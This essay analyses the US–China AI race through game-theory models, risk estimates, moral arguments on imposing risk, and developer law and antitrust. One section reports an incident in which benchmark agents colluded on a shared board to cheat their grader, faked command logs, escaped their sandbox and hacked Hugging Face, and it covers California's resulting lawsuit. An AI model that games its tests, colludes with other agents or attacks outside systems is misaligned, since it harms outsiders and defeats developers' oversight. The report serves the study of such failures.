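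Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers both outcomes equally fatal, so it should race. But even an imperfect agreement would make restraint safer if it brought the Chinese risk below 10%.

### Which game are they playing?

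Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. A government with those preferences should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. They infer from the large gap between the payoffs for cooperation and racing that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

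That is too optimistic, because a decisive military advantage would also make it terrible to be the only country that had stopped. If stopping alone is worth −50 instead of 0, the confidence a government needs that its rival will also stop rises from 11% to 86%. A government that preferred a joint halt could still race because it was only 80% sure its rival would stop.

Models that find a prisoner's dilemma can be just as sensitive to their assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for an AI disaster, so in it pausing alone always makes a country less secure, and a race is inevitable. A RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), weighs the benefit of being first against the risk of hurrying. In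 its model, countries are more likely to race when the benefit is larger. When the risk is larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time and finds that they could create the conditions for cooperation.

Much of the disagreement about the game is about how likely a disaster is. Suppose a country that races alone gets 20 if it keeps control of its AI and −20 if it doesn't, and the chance of losing control is r. Racing alone is then worth 20 − 40r. If r is 20%, racing alone is worth 12 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but if r is 30%, it is worth 8 and the game is a trust dilemma. This calculation keeps the other payoffs fixed, although a higher risk would also make a joint race worse. Two officials whose estimates of the risk differ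 by ten percentage points could therefore both reason correctly and give opposite advice.

Trump has called the danger a hoax and wants dominance, so his government's stated preferences look like those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who races whatever the rival does. China's real preferences are harder to infer, since it has neither proposed nor refused a joint limit. Even if China preferred joint restraint, it would race if it expected the United States to race regardless, so building trust is unlikely to be enough at present. Better detection would help whether governments prefer racing or joint restraint, but they must also believe that the rival would respond to what it detects.

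### What a lead is worth

The games above treat the two countries as equals, but a country that is well ahead has different incentives from one that is level with its rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race in which each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI turns out well with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

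When every team knows how capable the others are, the winner's choice is simple:

leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk. If two teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67%. Halving the enmity lowers that average to 42%, while keeping it at 1 but having five teams raises the average to 83%. These percentages depend on arbitrary scales and aren't forecasts, but they show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk.

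Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 67% to 50% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Governments that exchange information about their AI programs without agreeing on any limit could therefore increase the risk, although the model doesn't give teams the option of an agreement.

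The model supports Anthropic's claim that a large lead leaves room for safety. But the leader in the model uses that room because it wants to avoid a disaster. A government that doesn't expect a disaster might use its lead to go faster.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a leader and a follower would each choose to pause. A state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it raced and no chance if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and in a winner-takes-all contest a safe loss is worth 0. The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate how bad a disaster must be, on that scale, before a state prefers to pause. The leader in the table has an 88% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice.

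| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly matched | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Leader | At any cost of disaster | Above 1.4 |
| Follower | Above 3.6 | Above 16.4 |

If both states put the harm from a disaster at 2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. Evenly matched states with the same view would be in a trust dilemma. The leader therefore has the most reason to hold back, and the follower is the hardest to persuade to pause. American officials usually draw nearly the opposite conclusion, treating their lead as a reason not to slow down.

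The model makes pausing look easier than it would be, because a leader that pauses while the follower races still wins 62% of the time. The "pause" is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a complete stop. Slow development may be the more useful comparison for pacing. Roussel and colleagues also treat the race as a single decision, whereas governments could slow down for six months and then reconsider.

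The size of the United States' lead over China is uncertain. Trump said in September that it was at least a year, while Anthropic put it in May at "at least several months". If Trump is right, the United States may already have the sort of lead that Anthropic considers best for negotiating about safety. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could pace its development without China, since people who object to this usually assume that China would overtake it.

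### Does the leader pull the follower along?

Whether that assumption holds depends on how China keeps up. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close partly by smuggling chips and renting them abroad, and partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If distillation helps them a lot, American progress also speeds up Chinese progress, because each new American model gives Chinese developers a stronger model to learn from.

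Gan models this by splitting the follower's progress into its own research and what it picks up from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower slows down as it gets closer. With u as the ratio of copying to original research when the leader stops:

time to catch up ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If the follower copies nothing, a six-month lead lasts six months. If half its progress comes from copying, the lead lasts a little over eight months, and if four-fifths does, it lasts about twelve. These times assume that the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, so growing compute would shorten them.

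In Gan's main scenario, copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan inferred this figure, which nobody has measured, from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a leader six months ahead could stop for about twelve months before being caught. At the same ratio, the United States could stop for about two years if it were one year ahead, but for little more than one year if China relies mostly on its own research.

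The leader could slow down rather than stop completely. In Gan's model, it stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed in the main scenario. Its lead would still shrink, leaving it less time to react if the follower made a breakthrough.

Pausing alone can look almost as good as pausing together. In the same scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year to do safety research, and 27% if both pause. But these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes, for example because it then uses its AI to stop the other country's AI from doing harm. If the follower carries on regardless, even a two-year joint pause leaves a risk of 79%. The value of pausing alone depends heavily on whether a careful leader could later protect everyone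 from a careless follower, which nobody knows.

If copying is important, a government can also lengthen its lead by guarding its existing models, without training a larger one. Each month this adds to the follower's catch-up time gives the leader another month in which it could slow down. Beijing would probably see such measures as more containment, though, which could make a joint limit harder to negotiate.

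## Is it morally permissible to impose the risk on everyone else?

A government deciding whether racing is in its national interest can consider only its own citizens. Whether racing is morally permissible also depends on the risk to foreigners, because an AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that took no part in the race. Roughly 6.5 billion people, nearly four-fifths of humanity, live outside the United States and China.

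### How large the risk is

The AI systems that worry people most don't exist yet, so every estimate of their risk is a judgment. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. It is the better measure of the risk a developer imposes, since if each researcher is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the average of their answers. Estimates also vary greatly between groups. People who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before it began.

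The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer figures. A panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
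| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The eight-point gap by 2100 is the closest thing to an expert estimate of the added risk from rapid AI progress. But it is a difference between two possible worlds rather than two policies, and AI might progress rapidly even if no governments were racing.

Experts also disagree enormously about the size of the risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a group of skeptics, mainly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization. Some alarming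 estimates use a looser definition of catastrophe. The 272 experts in *Prioritizing risks from AI* gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, but that included any financial loss of at least $100 billion.

Even the skeptics' figure isn't negligible. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 0.12% chance would mean an expected toll of about 10 million people.

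### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its own systems while running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the target program can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

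The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Many agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On July 8 one of them set up a message board inside a software repository that all the agents could use, and about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They soon worked out how to generate the codes that would prove a successful break-in. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check their logs for how they had obtained the codes, so they tried to find out how the program worked.

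That search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One agent found working login details that someone had left exposed online. On July 11, agents uploaded malicious datasets, ran their own code on the company's servers and began moving through its systems. About 700 agents took part. The attack lasted until July 13, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

According to METR, the agents recognized in their recorded reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the other agents' research into cheating. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined. About 7% of the logs contained faked records of commands, though METR found only small tests of the technique. At least one agent refused because it judged the plan malicious, in a passage that a reader of *Brief independent investigation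 of agents’ behavior* singled out on the forum LessWrong.

The agents were trying to get a better test score, and METR didn't report any attempt to gain power over people. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but for the test OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking. METR's investigators had six days on site, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs, although agents running on that model had joined the attack.

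The incident shows that a frontier system can harm an outsider during a test, before its developer has decided to release it. A developer that trains a more capable model can no longer call this kind of harm unforeseeable. We can't tell from the incident whether 5% or 16% is closer to the truth.

### Is scaling necessary?

People may do things in self-defense that would otherwise be wrong, and the moral claim, unlike the legal one, doesn't depend on an armed attack. But it matters whom the defender harms, because an attacker has given up some protection from harm that a bystander still has. For example, a man under fire in a railway station may shoot back, but he may not throw a grenade that would probably kill the other passengers.

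People in Kenya or Brazil are bystanders to an AI race, and so are nearly all Americans and Chinese. A government that scales up AI doesn't aim to harm them. Most philosophers accept that a defender may expose bystanders to some risk as a side effect if no safer defense would work and the good at stake is much greater than the harm.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the other a specific, checkable limit, so it is hard to argue that no safer defense would work. Even a small chance of success can make such an offer worth trying, though supporters of racing reply that it would fail. Suppose that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, that a verified agreement would carry 3%, and that failed talks would waste time and raise the race's risk to 16%. Negotiating is then safer if it has more than about an 8% chance of success. If failed talks would raise the risk to 20%, the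 chance would have to be above about 29%. The risk after failed talks should be closer to 16% than 20%, because governments can negotiate without first stopping their own programs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the supposed benefits of racing at much lower risk. Countries also have options short of an agreement. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, so needing to stay ahead doesn't by itself mean needing to go as fast as possible.

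### What the extra risk must buy

Suppose China would build superintelligence alone if the United States held back, with a 10% chance of a worldwide catastrophe. If both countries race, the chance is 15%, and the United States shares responsibility only for the added five points. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, those five points would mean about 40 million expected deaths, more than 30 million of them outside the two countries.

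In return, the race would have to prevent something, presumably Chinese domination of the world. How bad that would have to be depends on how much less likely the race makes it:

minimum badness of domination = 5 points ÷ reduction in its probability

Here the badness of domination is a fraction of the badness of the catastrophe.

| The race makes Chinese domination less likely by | Domination must be at least |
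| --- | --- |
| 10 points | half as bad as the catastrophe |
| 25 points | a fifth as bad |
| 50 points | a tenth as bad |

An American official might find these conditions easy to meet. If the official thinks Chinese domination would be half as bad as the catastrophe, it is enough for the race to reduce the chance of Chinese domination by ten points. But if the race replaces Chinese domination with American domination, people elsewhere gain only the difference between the two. Someone in Indonesia might think that difference is a twentieth as bad as the catastrophe. For that person to break even, the race would have to reduce the chance of Chinese domination by 100 points, from certainty to zero.

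The race may achieve little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, there would be less domination to prevent. The risk could also be higher than five points. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race might encourage states to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, which could appeal especially to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet "dead hand" system was a precedent for automating a launch.

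The example also compares racing only with leaving the field to China. If an agreement with a 3% risk were available, supporters of racing would have to justify an extra 12 percentage points of risk.

Some people think Chinese domination would be nearly as bad for everyone as extinction, because a government with superintelligence might never lose power. On that view, imposing five percentage points of risk could be justified. However, everyone would then have to trust an American government that held the same power.

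### "Someone else will build it"

The most common defense of racing is that the dangerous system will exist no matter what one country does. Glover (1975) examined this sort of excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He thought that few people take the excuse very seriously, but that anyone who judges actions only by their consequences will find it very hard to answer.

The answer depends partly on how we judge contributions that seem too small to matter. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager notices the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits eat everyone's lunch. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), lecture notes on Glover's essay, calls his solution the "principle of divisibility", under which each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. A training run that raised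 the risk of extinction by only a hundredth of a percentage point would have an expected death toll of about 830,000.

That doesn't help if a rival would do exactly the same thing in one's place, since the total harm would be the same. But exact replacement is unlikely in AI. Glover also discusses "spirals", in which an action that seems to make no difference affects what other people do. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) points out that such an action does make some difference. Spirals are common in an AI race. Each large American training run gives Chinese officials a reason to approve a larger budget, and each new American model gives Chinese developers something to copy.

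The excuse also fits badly with the rest of the case for racing, because the United States gains nothing by building superintelligence first unless it matters who builds it. If it does matter, the United States is responsible for the difference it makes, including any extra risk.

On other moral views, an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference to the outcome. The Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, "but not through me". The legal philosopher John Gardner writes that it is natural to read this as splitting morality into two parts, one about changing the world and the other about not taking part in wrongs. Under the second part, a government shouldn't build a reckless system even if its rival will. That rule is demanding for a government that also has to protect its citizens, but it explains why "they would have done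 it anyway" usually sounds like a weak excuse after the fact.

### The lesser evil

A government can admit that racing endangers innocent people and still call it the lesser evil, since a reckless or tyrannical rival would be worse. Such reasoning is sometimes right. In a flood, officials may open a dam and submerge a few farms to save a city.

But the officials know that the flood is coming, and they have no safer way to save the city. They can also move the farmers out first and compensate them afterwards. In a race, a government can only forecast the greater evil, because it depends on what a rival will build and how it will behave. As with self-defense, the rival can make the same argument. Nobody could compensate the victims of a worldwide catastrophe. So a government that relies on this argument owes other countries safety testing, warnings, help with their defenses, and a real effort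 to make the race unnecessary, all before it imposes the risk.

### Consent

Lack of consent is not enough on its own to make it wrong to impose a risk. Nobody has asked the other 6.5 billion people whether they accept the risk from scaling up AI, but drivers also endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and few people think driving is wrong. Requiring unanimous consent for every risk would let a single objector block activities such as air travel.

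Driving puts pedestrians at risk, which is acceptable partly because most of them also travel by road, they can vote for lower speed limits, and insurers pay if a driver hits them. Frontier AI could also harm a farmer in Malawi, but its benefits may go largely to other people, the farmer has no vote in Washington or Beijing, and no insurer could pay for a worldwide catastrophe. A fair procedure would at least give that farmer's government a say.

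The evidence about what other countries want is mixed. The leaders of more than 20 countries and regions signed a call for binding safety measures in September, but India, Japan and Britain didn't. Some of America's allies probably prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. Several have signed a declaration on protecting chip supply chains, but that doesn't show that they accept a risk of extinction. In October 2025 a public statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Signatures on a statement aren't equivalent to a vote, but supporters of racing have nothing comparable to cite.

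*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues on ethical grounds that those who want to build artificial general intelligence should have to show that the risks are manageable, a reversed burden of proof that Druzin and colleagues favor in law. The paper doesn't conclude that governments should prohibit the work. Reversing the burden seems fair when most of those at risk have no say, although a government could reasonably answer that its rival hasn't met the burden either.

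### The most optimistic developer decides

When any one of several actors can impose a risk on everybody, the decision tends to fall to whoever worries least. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that a system is in fact too dangerous to build, and that each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one builds it is

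1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

With ten developers it would be 65%. None of them needs to be reckless or selfish. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so the developer that goes ahead may well be one that believes the lowest estimates.

In such cases, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that an actor give weight to the others' judgment as well as its own. A government or company that is much more confident than its peers should treat the difference as a reason for doubt.

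A cautious country can't remove the curse by itself, because its rival may still go ahead, but its restraint makes the system less likely to be built. If one of the five developers stepped back, the chance that somebody would build it would fall from 41% to 34%. The developers' mistakes probably aren't independent, since they read the same papers and use similar tests, so the real effect would be smaller. The curse can also work in reverse. If any one country could veto a safe and useful system, the most pessimistic country would decide, which is a reason to prefer majority decisions to vetoes.

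### The lives lost by delay

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) presents the most serious moral argument for speed. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and aging. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse aging, each year of delay would mean about 62 million more deaths. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

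The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%.

That figure is much less useful than it looks, because hardly anyone has to choose between now and never. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. If m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, m₁ the chance with it, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

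(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀, the annual risk of death, at 2.5%, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of humanity a year, because most people are still far from old age. The table shows how much this difference matters.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining AI risk | Launch at this risk if 2.5% of people die each year | Launch at this risk if 0.75% do |
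| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% |

If the risk is 15% now and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, launching immediately is best under Bostrom's assumption, but waiting several years is better at the actual death rate, even though both calculations count only people now alive. More elaborate versions of Bostrom's model allow for people who care less about the distant future or dislike large gambles, and many of these versions also favor waiting longer.

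Counting future generations would make an even bigger difference. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out, and according to the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a full judgment would have to include other important factors. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) looks at humanity's survival and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Binder also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is worrying when a few leaders decide for everyone. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who at 58 would gain more from a cure for aging than most people would, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in the present circumstances.

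The surgery comparison also fits a race poorly, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation is clearly in the patient's interest. A country that scaled up AI alone would be operating on eight billion people, some of whom would much rather wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off has a reason to hurry. That is a good answer to comfortable people who would happily wait fifty years, but it doesn't give a government the right to choose for poor people abroad without asking them.

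The paper suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment so that researchers can study the actual system. It does not recommend racing, and a close race would leave nobody enough time for that pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leader to use its lead to take extra precautions. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centers are idle.

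Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Chips and better algorithms could pile up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards, or the pause could become permanent and the benefits of AI never arrive. These are good reasons for governments to design a pause carefully and set an end date. They are also reasons not to race, since a frightened public might demand a badly designed and permanent ban after the first disaster.

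### Permission with conditions

Someone who accepts most of these objections may still think that a country can't stop while its rival continues. The Catholic bishops of the United States faced a similar problem with nuclear deterrence. They thought it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons against cities, but also feared what might happen if one side disarmed alone. Pope John Paul II told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence might still be morally acceptable "as a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament". In their 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace*, the bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". Their conditions can be applied fairly easily to scaling up AI.

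| The bishops' condition | The equivalent for scaling |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons exist only to stop others from using theirs, so plans to fight and win a nuclear war are unacceptable | A state scales only to keep a rival from dominating it, and makes no bid for dominance itself |
| Enough weapons to deter are enough, and seeking superiority is wrong | A state goes no faster than its defense requires |
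| Governments judge each new weapon by whether it makes disarmament more or less likely | Governments judge each larger training run by whether it makes a verifiable agreement more or less likely |

By this standard, current American policy isn't permissible. President Trump has said that the goal is to dominate and that the United States won't put on the brakes, so the policy fails the first condition and probably the other two. China's leaders haven't announced that goal, but they haven't offered a limit either. A country that trained at a moderate pace, supervised its developers and kept a specific offer open to its rival would have a much better case for imposing the risk.

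The conditions should probably be stricter for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal can deter for years without growing, whereas scaling means building a new and less familiar system each time. Permission for one training run therefore shouldn't carry over to the next, especially if the last run produced agents that attacked another company.

The bishops' example also shows how little such conditions may achieve. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing for about three years after their letter. The bishops reviewed the question in 1988 and criticized several American policies, but they kept their conditional acceptance. In 2017 Pope Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power disarmed in response. President Truman's 1950 condition for ending work on the hydrogen bomb had no deadline, and nobody met it.

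A condition is easy to ignore when the government that benefits from the permission also decides whether it has met the condition. It can nearly always describe some ongoing talks as progress, and one more training run rarely looks decisive. For a conditional permission to scale to differ much in practice from an unconditional one, a government would have to say in advance what it will offer and by what date, who outside the government will judge whether it has done so, and which training runs it will cancel if it hasn't.

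## May a company keep scaling because its rivals do?

Congress could require both Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, so they don't have to trust each other to do it together, as two rival governments would. A company that uses its rivals as an excuse to keep scaling should therefore at least be asking for such a law. Until Congress passes one, slowing down alone is a real risk, because a company that falls a year behind may lose its customers, its researchers and any influence over how others build AI.

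### What the law requires of a developer

Neither the European Union nor the United States caps training compute. Lawmakers have mostly used compute to decide which developers must test, document and report.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about a fiftieth of what Grok 4 used. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or make it withdraw the model from the European market. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves.

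California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with the strictest duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. According to Fortune (2026), the frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and companies may not mislead the public about whether they comply. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. Because the law holds companies to their own frameworks, a company takes on more legal risk if it breaks a strict commitment than if it follows a weak one.

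OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal obligations and uses the compute thresholds set in law. The company's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, is a separate document that may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on those thresholds.

Congress has passed no general law on training frontier models. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a White House executive order, a bipartisan draft bill and a proposal from OpenAI that all appeared within days of each other in June. Officials have so far intervened case by case. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that during the summer Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. It also reports that the White House met the largest developers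 in August to clear up confusion about its rules, but kept the resulting framework private. The federal government can therefore already keep a finished model from customers at short notice, but it hasn't used that power against a training run.

Company law doesn't require companies to race either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Their directors must balance returns to shareholders against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the business affects. Directors of an ordinary company, such as Google's parent, also have wide freedom to accept lower profits now for a considered reason.

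### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two fairly old laws. One forbids unfair, unlawful or deceptive business practices, and the other covers public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a town's water.

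The state has to deal with the fact that nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It argues that the attack was still "entirely foreseeable", for these reasons:

- OpenAI knew that its models could break into networks, and that they often behaved deceptively or destructively to finish a task.
- It left out or removed protections during training and testing that it builds into its public products.
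- It tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- In the preceding weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

OpenAI has also told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these self-reported incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

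OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by complaining that the state was singling it out over a problem that all the leading developers have found in their own models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That comes close to arguing that its rivals do the same, a defense American courts have long been wary of. In 1932 a federal appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings, and few other tugs did either. The court still found the owner liable, because a whole industry can be careless at once. California is suing under different laws, so the tugboat case doesn't settle this one, but a judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing was reasonable will probably want more than a comparison with Meta's testing.

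The comparison may even hurt the rest of the industry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other people's systems without permission, and a testing incident at Meta. After so many disclosures, any developer would find it hard to convince a court that the next escape was unexpected.

California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which would come to only $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents and two named defendants. The sum could be far larger if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement. An injunction would matter more, since it could let a state judge set conditions on how OpenAI trains and tests its models. But Bonta objects to unsafe testing, not to the size of the models, so if OpenAI lost and then secured its test environments, it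 could go on scaling as fast as before.

### Why the companies can't simply agree to slow down

An agreement among the leading developers to slow down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to restrict output almost as harshly as price-fixing. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed not to train larger models before 2028, each would be promising not to offer its customers a better product. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for the worst offenses.

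Good intentions are a weak defense to an antitrust charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Congress had decided in favor of competition, and a private group couldn't override that decision because it thought competition was unsafe. AI companies that colluded to prevent a dangerous race would be making much the same argument.

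European law is, if anything, more explicit, because it specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A court might treat AI developers differently because they would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a cleaner one, but few general counsels would want to take that risk.

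Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. But competition law still leaves companies some room. A company may slow down on its own, explain why in public and hope that others follow. Competitors may share safety research and write technical standards, provided they don't use them to shut out smaller firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi. Congress could also exempt an agreement on pace from competition law, as it did in 1950 for some agreements on defense production.

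Competitors are also free to lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, a right the Supreme Court has protected since 1961. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 is fairly close to such lobbying.

### The July statement and the September accord

The statement's 1,224 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, according to a count in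 Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Those are small minorities, but they include many of the people who decide how fast their companies go. OpenAI also helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The text is good evidence that the companies see the race as a trap, but signing it required no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that they would accept any particular limit. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the text was much too soft. He pointed out that if experts disagreed about a bridge the way they disagree about AI, the authorities would close it at once.

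Two months later, the companies got the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It describes four layers of control: systems that monitor a model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those systems, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord doesn't address how much compute a company may use or how quickly it may advance.

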